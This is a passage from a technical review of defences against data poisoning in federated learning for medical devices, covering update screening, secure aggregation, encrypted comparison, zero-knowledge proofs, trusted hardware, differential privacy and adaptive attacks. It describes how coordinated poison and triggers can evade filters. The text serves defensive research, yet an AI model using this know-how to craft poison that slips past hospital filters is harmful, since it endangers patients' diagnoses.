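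A client's trust score also falls slowly. If it starts at 1 and the client gets the worst possible $q$ in every round, the score is still 0.59 after five rounds and takes about 18 rounds to reach 0.15. An attacker could behave well until the last few rounds, when Tolpegin and colleagues found poisoning to be most harmful.

The method slows devices only slightly. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, a round took 3.22 seconds, compared with 3.13 for FedAvg. Masking added 0.12 seconds, but the reported upload was 0.05 seconds shorter even though clients sent 9.7% more data. If the upload had taken 9.7% longer, the total overhead would have been about 0.16 seconds, still minor for a gateway. The server needed 96 milliseconds to combine the updates, compared with 146 for Krum and 62 for FedAvg.

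### Screening without a fixed number of attackers

FLAegis, proposed by Mármol Campos and colleagues, does not require the number of attackers as an input, but it assumes that they are a minority. The server sorts parameter values into 45 bands to make consistent differences between clients easier to detect, and compares every pair of clients by cosine similarity. If the clients form more than one cluster, the server splits them into two groups and excludes the smaller one. It then sets each parameter to the value where the remaining clients' values are most concentrated.

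In tests on handwritten characters with 50 clients, FLAegis classified every client correctly under label flipping when 10% to 40% of them were malicious. The shared model's accuracy stayed between 83% and 84%, close to the 84.5% that FedAvg reached without an attack.

FLAegis was less effective against an attack in which all malicious clients copy the unusual update of one honest client. The copied update is genuine, but twenty copies give it far too much weight. With 40% malicious clients, FLAegis classified 82% of clients correctly and model accuracy was 81.5%. Replacing the second step with plain averaging reduced model accuracy to 59.2%, which is good evidence for using a robust aggregation rule after the detector.

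FLAegis also excludes many honest clients. With no attackers present, it wrongly excluded 9 to 12 of the 50 clients, an accuracy of 76% to 82%. In one of the subtler attacks, with 10% of clients malicious, it classified 73% of all clients correctly, compared with 90% if it had simply treated every client as honest.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, take a different approach and first learn how honest clients behave. For the first 5 to 15 rounds, the server assumes that nobody is attacking. It groups the clients by the similarity of their updates and records the average similarity $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the main group. Afterwards it calculates

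$$d_i = \frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

for each client and excludes those above a limit. If $\mu$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the limit is 3, the server excludes a client with a similarity of 0.2, which is four standard deviations away. It would also exclude one with 0.95 for being too similar to the others.

The tests used 50 clients, half of which trained in each round, and covered network traffic, clothing images and handwritten digits. On one traffic dataset, with 25% malicious clients and five opening rounds, the model recognised 76.8% of the attacked class with GShield and almost none with Krum, trimmed mean or the median. The gap was smaller on clothing images, where the model recognised 92.3% with GShield and 80.5% with Krum. On a second traffic dataset, the model recognised only 54% of the attacked class with Krum, but little of this damage showed in its overall F1 score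 of 0.975.

GShield depends on the opening rounds being clean. If someone has already tampered with a hospital's records, the server may learn to treat the poisoned updates as normal. Using more opening rounds did not always help. On the first traffic dataset, with 25% malicious clients, recognition of the attacked class fell to 62.3% when GShield used 15 opening rounds. A hospital that joins later with different patients might also be mistaken for an attacker.

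### The cost of excluding a client

The main benefit of update screening is that it needs no cooperation from the client. This is a strong reason to use it in a federation of phones and home hubs, whose owners the server cannot vet.

A server that screens model updates can only accept, reduce or reject a client's contribution as a whole. If a hospital has 40 false labels among 22,400 recordings, excluding it also removes 22,360 good recordings. In FedCVD, excluding the largest hospital would remove about 43% of the data. FLAegis lost only about a percentage point of accuracy when it excluded a fifth of its honest clients, but those clients held handwriting from 50 people, and the others could largely replace them. A federation of five hospitals has too few clients to make up for an excluded one in this way.

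It also matters whether the filter excludes the same clients every round. Al-Sharo and colleagues' filter wrongly rejected 7.2% of honest clients, and 16.8% when the clients' data differed sharply. They do not report whether the 16.8% was spread across all honest hospitals, with each missing about one round in six, or fell on the same hospitals every round. The first would do little harm, but in the second case the model would learn nothing from the patients of one honest hospital in six. Giving suspect clients less weight is gentler than excluding them, but it leaves some of the poison in the model.

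### Filtering and screening together

None of these five systems filters data on the client. The clearest test of client-side filtering and update screening together is still the one by Zhao and colleagues, who had to add the screening to ProtegoFed once some clients skipped the filter. That test used a language model, and there seems to be no comparable test on medical device data.

GShield is designed to reject poor-quality updates as well as malicious ones, so it might exclude an honest hospital because of a faulty sensor. A client-side filter could prevent this by removing the faulty readings first. In the example with 40 false labels, a filter with 90% recall and 60% precision would remove 36 of them and 24 good recordings, far fewer than the 22,360 lost by excluding the hospital. But both the filter and GShield tend to flag unusual data. A hospital with many rare cases could lose some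 of them to its own filter, and the server could still reject its update.

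## Privacy protection and proof that a client filtered its data

Update screening compares individual clients' updates, but secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing them. Hospitals have good reason to want that protection, since *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Federated Learning for the Internet of Healthcare Things* (Mosaiyebzadeh, Pouriyeh and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which attackers recovered private training data from shared gradients within a few iterations. A filter on the client avoids the conflict because it examines the records before the client hides anything, but the server then has to trust that the client ran the filter.

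### How masks hide an update

Suppose three clients each want to send one number. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one client adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own. All sums wrap around at 100, so 103 becomes 3 and −94 becomes 6.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 and +25 | 70 |
| B | 7 | −40 and +60 | 27 |
| C | −9 | −25 and −60 | 6 |
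| Total | 3 | 0 | 103, which becomes 3 |

The masks cancel, so the server receives only the sum of the updates, which is 3. Three honest updates of 1 would give the same total, so the server cannot detect that client C sent −9. It also cannot run Krum, compare the updates' directions or limit their lengths. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), each client also applies its weighting factor to its update before masking it, so the server cannot check the weighting either.

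The server still knows which clients took part and can test the new model. However, *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the server may have no validation data, and a test on clean data would miss a backdoor. Even if the server noticed damage, it could not trace the damage to a client.

If client C drops out after agreeing on its masks, A and B's numbers add up to 97, which still includes C's masks of 25 and 60. The other clients hold pieces of C's key, which the server can use to rebuild the masks and recover the correct total of 12. But if C's message was only late, the server could then unmask it. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask, and the others help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its private one, but not both. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), this protection assumes that the server reports dropouts honestly and consistently.

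Masking takes little computation in a small federation, as TW-Fed's timings on a Raspberry Pi showed. *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) notes that the work of rebuilding masks grows with the square of the number of clients. Five hospitals form 10 pairs, while 1,000 phones form 499,500. In a small federation, however, A and B could subtract their own updates from the total and work out C's.

### Comparing encrypted updates

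Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *ShieldFL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses it to screen updates with two servers, each holding half of the key. The servers find the update least similar to the previous round's aggregate and treat it as the reference for a poisoned update. They give the other updates more weight the less they resemble it. Ma and colleagues report accuracy gains of 30% to 80% under two attacks. However, the method chooses a reference in every round, so in a round without attackers it would treat the most unusual honest hospital's update as poisoned.

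ShieldFL depends on the two servers not colluding, but *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that clients' updates can be exposed even when the servers don't collude. The first server adds the same random noise to an update and the previous aggregate before the second server decrypts them. If the update is 5, the aggregate 4 and the noise 30, the second server sees 35 and 34 and learns that the update is 1 larger than the aggregate. Every client knows the previous aggregate, so any one of them could reveal everybody's update to the second server by passing it on.

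Wu and colleagues argue that adding separate noise to each number would make the similarity wrong. This seems mistaken, because the first server knows the noise and can subtract its effect. For example, if the numbers are 5 and 4 and the noise is 30 and 20, the second server would multiply 35 by 24 to get 840. The first server could then subtract $20 \times 5$, $30 \times 4$ and $30 \times 20$ under encryption, which leaves the correct product, 20.

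Wu and colleagues' repair uses a stronger form of encryption that lets the first server multiply the encrypted updates and add noise only to the results. It needs two exchanges between the servers instead of four, and the messages are far smaller. ShieldFL encrypts each parameter separately, at 6,144 bits or more, so a model with TW-Fed's 119,812 parameters would take about 92 megabytes per client per round. The newer scheme packs 2,048 parameters together and would need about 1.7 megabytes, compared with 0.5 unencrypted. If one server breaks the protocol, the updates stay private but the result may be wrong. An optional step also excludes clients whose weight is below a limit, with 0.05 as the suggested value. In a federation of more than 20 equally weighted clients, that limit could exclude everyone.

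*PDSA-FL* (2025) also screens by similarity without exposing the clients' parameters, and reports shorter computing times for clients in simulations.

### Screening groups of clients

The server can also divide the clients into random groups, run secure aggregation within each group and screen each group's total. SAFELearning takes this approach, and Wehbi and colleagues note that its cryptography adds computation. But smaller groups reduce the masking work, since splitting 100 clients into ten groups of ten cuts the number of masking pairs from 4,950 to 450. Each client must trust the others in its group not to pool their updates to expose its own.

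Larger groups give more privacy but make poison harder to find. If honest clients send +1 and an attacker sends −3, the attacker's group averages 0 in a group of four and 0.6 in a group of ten. When the server rejects a group, it also loses the updates from that group's honest clients. With 10% of clients malicious, about 66% of groups of four contain no attacker, but only 35% of groups of ten do. Most groups of ten therefore contain one, and comparing the groups with one another no longer works. Five hospitals are too few to divide in this way.

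### Proving that an update obeys a limit

A client can instead prove something about an update without revealing it. It first publishes a commitment to each number $w$:

$$c = wG + oH$$

$G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve, and $o$ is a random number that hides $w$. The client cannot later claim a different $w$, and the sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their numbers. The client then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the hidden numbers meet a condition without learning the numbers. If the condition limits the length of the update, a malicious client cannot outweigh nine honest ones by sending −9 instead of −1, though it can still send −1.

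*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a similar proof would take, one showing that a client has correctly scaled its update to length 1. On a large cloud machine, a client would need about 16 seconds to produce the proof for 100,000 parameters and 156 seconds for a million, and a phone would be much slower. Checking the proofs of 100 clients would take 17 and 168 seconds for the same two sizes.

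This proof does not limit the update's original length. The client commits to that length separately, and the server multiplies it back in before averaging. The protocol sets no maximum length, apart from a general rule that keeps numbers small enough to calculate with. An attacker whose update points in an acceptable direction could therefore enlarge it. Requiring each client to prove that its length, a single number, is below a limit would prevent this with little overhead.

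### Checking the server as well

The main aim of Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol is to catch a dishonest server. A server might skip the screening, leave out a hospital's update or publish a different model from the one it calculated. Their protocol makes it prove three things in every round:

1. It correctly calculated the similarity between each update and the sum of all updates.
2. It accepted exactly those updates whose similarity reached the published threshold.
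3. The new model is the average of the accepted updates.

Clients publish their signed commitments on a bulletin board that nobody can edit, such as a blockchain. Anyone can then check the server's proofs against the complete list. The guarantee holds even if the server and some clients cheat together, provided clients also supply the scaling proof. The screening assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious.

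Division and square roots are expensive to prove, so the protocol rewrites the comparison. For an update $w_i$ of length 1, a sum of updates $\bar w$ and a threshold $T$, the server accepts the update if

$$\langle \bar w, w_i \rangle^2 \ge T^2 \lVert \bar w \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \langle \bar w, w_i \rangle \ge 0$$

Suppose $T$ is 0.9, three clients send (1, 0) and one sends (0, 1), so $\bar w$ is (3, 1). The right-hand side is $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The first three clients each score $3^2 = 9$ and pass, while the fourth scores 1 and fails. The proofs hide which clients failed and how many, partly so that attackers cannot learn how close they came to the threshold.

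The server receives every update in plain form. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately leave out secure aggregation, so their protocol does not resolve the conflict between secure aggregation and screening. The protocol also proves nothing about what a client did before committing to its update. They mention RFLPV, a 2024 IoMT system that combines privacy, robustness and verifiable aggregation, but say it does not verify the screening decisions.

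Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the screening on handwriting, tweets and artificial data, with six attacks and 10% to 40% malicious clients. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 for FLAegis (the team's earlier method), 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The screening's lead over the median comes entirely from the handwriting, since the median lost less on the tweets (2.1 points against 3.0) and on the artificial data (2.4 against 3.2). The team presents the screening's result as the best apart from FLAegis, but the figures better support the conclusion that rules simple enough to prove reduce accuracy only slightly.

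They also built a prototype. At the sizes they tested, the server created the proofs within minutes, verification took minutes too, and the proofs occupied hundreds of megabytes. For larger federations they give estimates:

| Parameters | Clients | Time to create proofs | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
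| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 seconds | 842 seconds |

The first two proving times are hard to reconcile, because ten times as many parameters should take nearly ten times as long. Storage may be a bigger obstacle than time. A commitment on the curve used in the prototype takes about 29 bytes, so 100 clients with a million parameters each would publish 2.9 gigabytes of commitments per round before the server added any proofs. ResNet-18, which Chen and colleagues trained on chest X-rays, has about 11 million parameters. Storage and proving time look manageable for a few hospitals with a small ECG model.

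The same techniques could in principle prove that a client filtered its data. The client would have to commit to every recording, then prove each step of the clustering and the hundreds of training steps that followed. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoided sorting and most clustering because proving them takes so much computation, and proving the training would add far more.

### Trusted hardware on the client

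A trusted execution environment offers a cheaper kind of proof, called remote attestation:

1. The server sends the client a random number, so that the client cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The client's processor calculates a hash of the program in its protected area.
3. The processor signs the hash, the random number and the program's output with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed filter.

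Wehbi and colleagues designed FL-PBM's filter to run in such an environment. Training has to run there too, and the signature has to cover the finished update. Otherwise, a malicious client could run the filter, collect the signature and then train on the unfiltered records.

Suitable processors exist at every level of the network. Many phones and gateways use Arm Cortex-A processors with TrustZone, which separates protected code from the rest. Some wearable chips, such as Nordic's nRF5340, have a smaller version of TrustZone, but chips built on the older Cortex-M4 core do not. Hospital servers can use Intel's SGX and TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. However, the device maker decides whether to enable the feature and whose code may use it, and TrustZone needs a protected key and extra software for attestation. A federation could hardly rely on attestation from a device like the Contec monitor, given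 its unchecked update function.

Memory is another limit. At two bytes per reading, about 50 ten-second ECG recordings would fill the 512 kilobytes of memory on the nRF5340's main processor. For most wearables, the phone or gateway would have to run the filter.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. Researchers have extracted secrets from SGX more than once, and an attacker who owns a phone or gateway can work on it undisturbed. Hospitals could use the same hardware at the server. SEAR, a system that Lesaignoux and colleagues cite, screens updates inside a trusted execution environment, so the server's operators need not see them.

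### Correct code and false readings

Attestation shows which program ran but not whether its input was true. If altered firmware in a bedside monitor raises every low oxygen reading, the gateway can run the agreed filter on the false values and still produce a valid signature. A commitment has the same limit, since it prevents a client from changing a number later but doesn't show that the number was true.

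Sensors could sign their readings before sending them. This would stop an intruder on the radio link or in the gateway from changing them, but it would not help with a loose electrode, a monitor connected to the wrong patient's file or a compromised sensor. Signing the ECG also doesn't protect the diagnosis, which a clerk could later change from "atrial fibrillation" to "normal" in the patient record. Hospitals can require staff to sign their labels, which helps to trace a false label but doesn't prevent one.

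An attacker can also choose which data the filter receives. A client that withholds every recording of a rare arrhythmia gives the filter only genuine readings with correct labels. At best, attestation limits a malicious client to what an honest client with poisoned data could do. This is still useful because the client cannot skip the filter, but the protection depends on how well the filter detects poisoning.

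### What the filter reveals

A centroid computed from one recording exposes that recording, and comparing successive centroids can expose a new patient. Removal counts can also leak information, even when a client never reports them, because under FedAvg each client tells the server how many records it trained on. If a hospital is known to hold 22,400 recordings and reports 22,340, the filter removed 60. If the hospital adds one patient and the number of removals rises by one, that patient's recording probably looked abnormal. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that a list of which clients the server rejected, and when, may also be sensitive.

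Secure aggregation can protect some of this information. FedDiv's server needs only weighted averages of the clients' six numbers, which it could calculate from masked totals. Masking is harder in ProtegoFed and in the filter by Chen and colleagues, because their servers have to compare individual centroids. A blockchain can increase exposure. In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), clients vote on updates posted to a shared chain, so every client sees every update.

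### How noise affects detection

The noise that differential privacy adds should prevent anyone from telling whether a particular patient's record was in the data. The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of failure. If each recording's features have a length of at most 1, a standard formula for the noise on each number in a centroid of $m$ recordings is

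$$\sigma = \frac{2}{m} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is about $9.7/m$. For a centroid of 64 numbers that summarises 1,000 recordings, the noise has a length of about 0.08, which would rarely matter. For a centroid of the same size that summarises 20 recordings of a rare arrhythmia, the length is 3.9. Two centroids can be at most 2 apart, so this noise would hide the differences between them. ProtegoFed's centroids have 16,384 numbers, and even with 1,000 samples the noise would have a length of 1.2, which is longer than the centroid.

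Noise on updates is at least as harmful to screening. Suppose six honest clients have identical updates of length 1. Each update has 135,000 parameters, about the size of FedMamba-IoMT's model, and each client adds noise of 0.01 per parameter. The noisy updates' cosine similarity to the median update would fall below 0.5, so a server that required 0.8 would reject all six. The formula requires about a thousand times as much noise to hide a whole update at the same $\epsilon$. A server that can see the updates should therefore screen them first and add noise to the average afterwards.

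*A Differentially Private Federated Learning Model Against Poisoning Attacks in Edge Computing* (2023) claims an optimal trade-off between security, efficiency and accuracy. There seem to be no direct measurements of how noise changes the precision and recall of a client-side filter, so the calculations above are a rough guide.

Differential privacy offers some resistance to poisoning because it limits the influence of any one record. Ignoring $\delta$, one poisoned record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, or about 2.7 when $\epsilon$ is 1. For 100 poisoned records at the same $\epsilon$, the limit is $e^{100}$, which is too large to offer protection.

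A client can filter its original records and add noise only during training, so the noise doesn't affect detection. But the filter may then weaken the privacy guarantee. Suppose a cluster has 50 recordings labelled "normal", 50 labelled "atrial fibrillation" and one more. Under a majority vote, the label of that last recording decides which 50 of the others the client deletes. Changing that label swaps one group of 50 for the other in the training data, and noise calibrated to hide a change in one record is too weak to hide this hundred-record difference.

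## Wrong removals, missed poison and attackers who know the filter

A client can prove that it ran its filter even if the filter removed the wrong records. The filter can delete good recordings and keep poisoned ones in the same pass, and an attacker who knows how it works can make both errors more likely.

### Poison, faults and rare patients

A row of narrow spikes in an ECG recording may come from a pacemaker, electrical interference, or an attacker who added a trigger. In each case the recording lies far from the average for its label, few other recordings resemble it, and the model may fit it poorly at first. A filter that relies on these properties will give the recording a high anomaly score whatever the cause.

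The hospital should remove the trigger, repair or discard the recording with interference, and keep the pacemaker patient's recording. It can often tell which case it faces from information outside the recording. The patient's file may list a pacemaker, and a device log may show a loose electrode. The clustering, gradient and loss filters described earlier do not use this information.

Readings from some groups of patients are also more likely to look like faults. Finger-clip oxygen sensors tend to read too high in people with darker skin, so a filter that checks these readings against blood tests could flag data from these patients more often than data from others.

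### What a 5% error rate costs

If 100 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, a filter with 95% recall that wrongly flags 5% of clean samples removes 95 poisoned samples and 495 clean ones, so its precision is $95/590$, or about 16%. If 100 of the clean samples come from patients with a rare condition and the filter flags 40 of them, it removes 40% of the clean data from those patients.

| Samples | Before filtering | Removed | Left for training |
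|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Clean, rare condition | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Clean, all others | 9,800 | 455 | 9,345 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 9,410 |

Precision is low because poisoned samples are rare. With only 10 poisoned samples, the same filter would have a precision of about 2%. In the original example, the filter would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean samples for half of its removals to be poison.

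The filter removes 40% of the examples of the rare condition, but under 5% of the other clean samples. Deleting 495 clean samples at random would have removed about five rare cases. The 40 it flagged are probably also the least typical, so the remaining 60 show less of the condition's variety.

The damage would barely lower overall accuracy, because so few test patients have the condition. Even recall for the condition might look unchanged if the hospital ran the same filter over its test data, because the filter would delete the records of many patients the model now misses.

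One precaution is to limit removals to 5% of each label. If the rare condition has its own label, it then loses at most five samples. But the 100 patients may share a common label, such as "atrial fibrillation", with 1,900 others. The filter could then remove 100 samples from that label, all of which could come from the patients with the rare condition.

### When clients' data differ

A limit that suits one hospital can be wrong for another. Suppose heart rates at an adult hospital average 75 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 12, and the filter flags readings more than three standard deviations from that average, which means below 39 or above 111. At a children's hospital with an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 15, the same limits would flag nearly half of readings.

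Studies of update screening have measured this effect more often than studies of sample filters have. FedMamba-IoMT's screening, for example, rejected more than twice as many honest clients when their data differed sharply. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) say that when clients hold different proportions of each label, defences often flag honest outliers as attackers, while carefully crafted malicious updates get through.

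*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) compares seven older detectors with a new one, SafeFL, on five non-IID image datasets. With no attackers present, one older detector, FLAME, wrongly flagged 35% to 44% of honest clients, and another, FLDetector, flagged 32% to 48%. On CIFAR-10, the final model was 72% accurate with FLAME and 84% accurate with SafeFL. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the methods, but losing about two-fifths of the honest clients probably reduced FLAME's accuracy.

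A model can detect rare classes poorly even when all clients have similar data. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, trained a detector of network attacks on ten such clients. They added differential-privacy noise during training and combined the clients' updates by taking the median. The F1 score was 0.95 without the noise and 0.74 at a strict privacy setting ($\epsilon = 1$). At that setting, the model detected 52.5% of one rare type of attack and only one of the five samples of the rarest type.

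Tory and colleagues think the noise is the main cause. They used the median in all these tests, so the results don't show how much the median contributed. They expect non-IID data to make the problem worse but did not test this.

Their summary measure, the detection rate of the worst-detected class divided by that of the best-detected class, can also mislead. At a milder privacy setting, the ratio rose from 0.47 to 0.58 when 40% of clients flipped labels. An attack can raise the ratio just by lowering the detection rate of the best-detected class, so a study should report the rate for every class.

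### Attempts to spare unusual clients

One remedy is to compare each client only with similar clients. If the children's hospital used limits based on other children's hospitals, it would flag only readings below 65 or above 155, which make up well under 1% of its data. But small groups are easier to take over. An attacker who controls just two of 20 hospitals would have a majority in a group of three that included both. Grouping hospitals by facts they declare in advance, such as patients' ages and device models, would at least stop an attacker from choosing a group by adjusting its updates.

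*Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, by Domingo-Ferrer, Singh and Blanco-Justicia, aims to detect poisoning without excluding legitimate clients whose data differ from the majority's. It reports that its method produced more accurate models than leading detection methods did on three datasets. This is encouraging, but average accuracy doesn't show how minority groups fared.

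*FedPCA* (2025) tries to distinguish clients with mislabelled data from clients with rare data by measuring each client's training loss and "dispersion score". Both kinds of client have a high loss, but those with rare data also have a low dispersion score, while mislabelled clients have a higher loss than their score would predict. The server uses these differences to sort clients into common, rare and mislabelled groups. The paper reports that the method identifies mislabelled clients effectively. A hospital with both rare patients and labelling errors would be harder to classify, and an attacker might try to imitate the rare group.

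The server can also reduce a suspect client's weight without excluding it. *Fairis* (2026) keeps every client's weight above zero. In tests with three clients on credit and income data, one client tried to make the model unfair to a group of people. Its weight fell to between 0.5% and 18%, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 40% under FedAvg. With a gentler setting, the attacker's weight was 11% to 23%.

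A weight of 0.5% would almost exclude an honest hospital. With non-IID data and no attack, no method in the comparison was fairest across all datasets and numbers of clients.

Wrongly accusing a client can harm the client as well as the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damaged reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments, and warns that such treatment discourages participation. If a hospital leaves for this reason, the federation loses the data from that hospital's unusual patients. SafeFL ignores a flagged client only for the current round, which limits the harm from an occasional mistake.

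### Poison designed to pass the filter

All these remedies are based on the assumption that poison looks unusual, and are meant to stop the filter from removing other unusual data. Koh and colleagues challenge that assumption, and their paper is the main objection to data sanitisation as a whole.

The study tested five filters, one at a time. Two measured distance from the class average, and the others used training loss, distance to the nearest neighbours, and how well a sample fitted the main patterns in the data. The attacker could add poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of every class, so in total it removed more samples than the attacker had added.

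The attacks still raised the test error from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film review classifier. On handwritten digits, the error rose from 7.5% to about 14% or 15%, depending on the filter.

Filters can fail because they assume that each poisoned sample looks anomalous on its own. An attacker can coordinate the samples so that each looks ordinary but together they change the model a great deal. The existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried did not get past the filters. One older attack raised the spam classifier's error only to 10% against the loss filter, while an improved version that took the filter into account raised it to about 24%. A filter can therefore look strong in a test because the attacker ignored it.

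The experiments favour the attacker in several ways. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers. The attacker aimed to increase errors in general, whereas an attacker in a hospital might want to hide one diagnosis. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the defender trained the model differently from how the attacker expected.

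Flipping labels alone was also much less effective. Koh and colleagues conclude that attackers seem to need control of the input to do great damage despite a filter. A records clerk who can edit only the diagnosis field is therefore less of a threat to a filtered system than someone who controls a monitor's firmware.

In a federation, an intruder at one hospital lacks some of this knowledge because they cannot see the other hospitals' records. But if the filter uses only local data and the shared model, an intruder with full access to the hospital's systems can see everything that affects the filter's decisions. Keeping the filter's code secret would be poor protection when every client has a copy.

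Koh and colleagues also left out an attack that could matter more in medicine. They mention in a footnote that an attacker might place poison so that the filter discards especially useful clean samples. The filter could then remove a hospital's data on rare patients even if it caught all the poison.

### Later replies and adaptive tests

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* accepts that stronger attacks easily break these filters and favours changing the training method instead. It lists approaches that reduce the effect of poison without having to identify it, such as limiting the size of each sample's gradient and combining the predictions of several models. But limiting gradients can also reduce what a model learns from rare patients. Tory and colleagues cite earlier work in which private training, which limits gradients and adds noise, harmed underrepresented classes most.

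An adaptive test uses an attack designed with the defence in mind. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* includes an attack it calls adaptive, with 30% of clients malicious. The ranges in the table cover all five datasets.

| Detector | Honest clients wrongly flagged, no attack | Honest clients wrongly flagged, adaptive attack | Attackers missed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
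| FLAME | 35–44% | 18–33% | 18–34% |
| FLDetector | 32–48% | 13–22% | 16–33% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% | 16–30% | 25–47% |
| DeepSight | 0–8% | 19–28% | 19–29% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 3–14% | 10–23% | 14–57% |
| FreqFed | 11–19% | 8–34% | 10–30% |
| FedREDefense | 7–26% | 7–33% | 0–30% |
| SafeFL | 0–2% | 4–9% | 0–3% |

The paper appears to have swapped its two error rates, and the table above corrects for this. In another of its tests, it reports that FLDetector wrongly flagged every honest client, missed no attackers and was 70% accurate. But 30% of clients were malicious, so a detector with those error rates would have flagged everyone and been only 30% accurate. Swapping the rates back would mean that FLDetector flagged nobody, which gives the reported 70%.

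SafeFL's server creates 100 artificial samples from the way the shared model has changed over the first rounds, tests each client's model on them, and keeps the largest group of clients with similar losses. The results look excellent, but the attack used in the test came from earlier research. Unless the team tailored it to SafeFL, the test didn't include an attacker who knew the defence.

A second version of SafeFL, as described, treats half of the clients as suspicious in every round. With no attackers, it should therefore classify only half of the clients correctly, but the paper reports 92% to 99%. This casts some doubt on the paper's other figures too.

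All eight detectors work at the server. The nearest equivalent test of a client-side filter is in ProtegoFed, where malicious clients sent false centroids. That attack targeted the messages between clients and server and did not test whether the filter could recognise a disguised sample. Nobody seems to have published a test of a client-side filter on medical device signals against poison designed to get past it.

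### What a certified bound promises

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within stated limits, including one nobody has invented yet, can do more than a certain amount of damage. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an approximate bound of this kind for distance filters. Koh and colleagues concentrated on the spam and film review datasets partly because the other two datasets had some certified bounds and were less vulnerable.

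Suppose a hospital divides its recordings into 50 fixed parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on a new patient. Forty vote for atrial fibrillation and ten for a normal rhythm. An attacker would have to change 15 votes to produce a tie. Since each altered recording affects only one model, altering 14 recordings cannot change the diagnosis, however carefully the attacker chooses them.

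Each hospital in a federation could train its own model and cast one vote on each diagnosis. If the vote were four to one, poisoning any one hospital could not change the diagnosis. But the hospitals would give up the shared model, which was the reason for federating. Under FedAvg, one hospital's poisoned update changes the model that all the others train in the next round, so a four-to-one vote no longer guarantees that the diagnosis is safe from one poisoned hospital.

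Bounds for filters assume a limit on the poisoned share of the data, but if ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data, 3% of the federation's total could be 30% of one hospital's. The bounds may also require the centroids of the clean data, which no client has. A bound that assumes similar training and test data doesn't hold when a model trained at an adult hospital is used at a children's hospital, and a bound for a linear classifier doesn't apply to a neural network.

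Even a valid bound on average error could allow a model to miss every case of a rare condition.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use real signals from medical devices, including their ordinary faults. Nguyen and colleagues warn that MNIST's handwritten digits can make methods seem to generalise better than they do.

Simulated clients should differ as real hospitals do. Researchers often create non-IID data by giving clients different proportions of each class, and Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with only one degree of such imbalance. This method leaves out differences in equipment and coding habits, both of which are present in FedCVD's four ECG sources. A researcher could run a filter on these sources as they are, then shuffle the same recordings among four artificial clients and run it again. Any increase in wrong removals with the real sources would show the effect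 of the differences between sites.

Tests should assume that the attacker knows the filter, its limits and any information the server sends to clients, and can redesign the poison after seeing what the filter catches. Separate tests should cover an attacker who can change only labels and one who can also change signals. The defender should get a clean validation set only if a hospital would have one. Nguyen and colleagues criticise many defences in federated learning on graphs for assuming that such a set is available.

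Researchers should report wrong removals for each hospital, diagnosis and patient group, both with and without an attack, and compare the filter with random deletion of the same number of samples. Estimates for rare patients are useful only if the test includes enough of them. If a filter flags 40 of 100 such patients, the true rate probably lies between 30% and 50%, but five patients are too few for a useful estimate.

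The tests should also use several random choices of malicious clients. In one of the network-traffic tests by Sameera and colleagues, a model trained with the trimmed mean recognised 14.6% of the attacked class when 5% of clients were malicious and 76.0% when 10% were. More attackers should not help the model, so much of the difference was probably due to chance.

Real recordings contain undetected label errors, so some removals that look wrong would be correct. Estimating how many would require cardiologists to reread a sample of the flagged recordings without knowing which ones the researchers had poisoned.

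## Running a filter in clinical practice

In most studies, a filter runs on a fixed dataset. In a hospital, new recordings arrive every day, staff correct labels weeks later, and somebody has to decide what to do with each recording the filter flags.

### Where the filter runs

A sensor patch has only its own readings, so it can flag a flat line or an impossible value but little else. A phone or gateway receives several signals with their timestamps and can compare them. The diagnosis is usually added to the recording later, in the patient's file, so a check for false labels normally has to run on the hospital server. If a phone trains the model, it needs the labels too, and the whole filter has to run on the phone.

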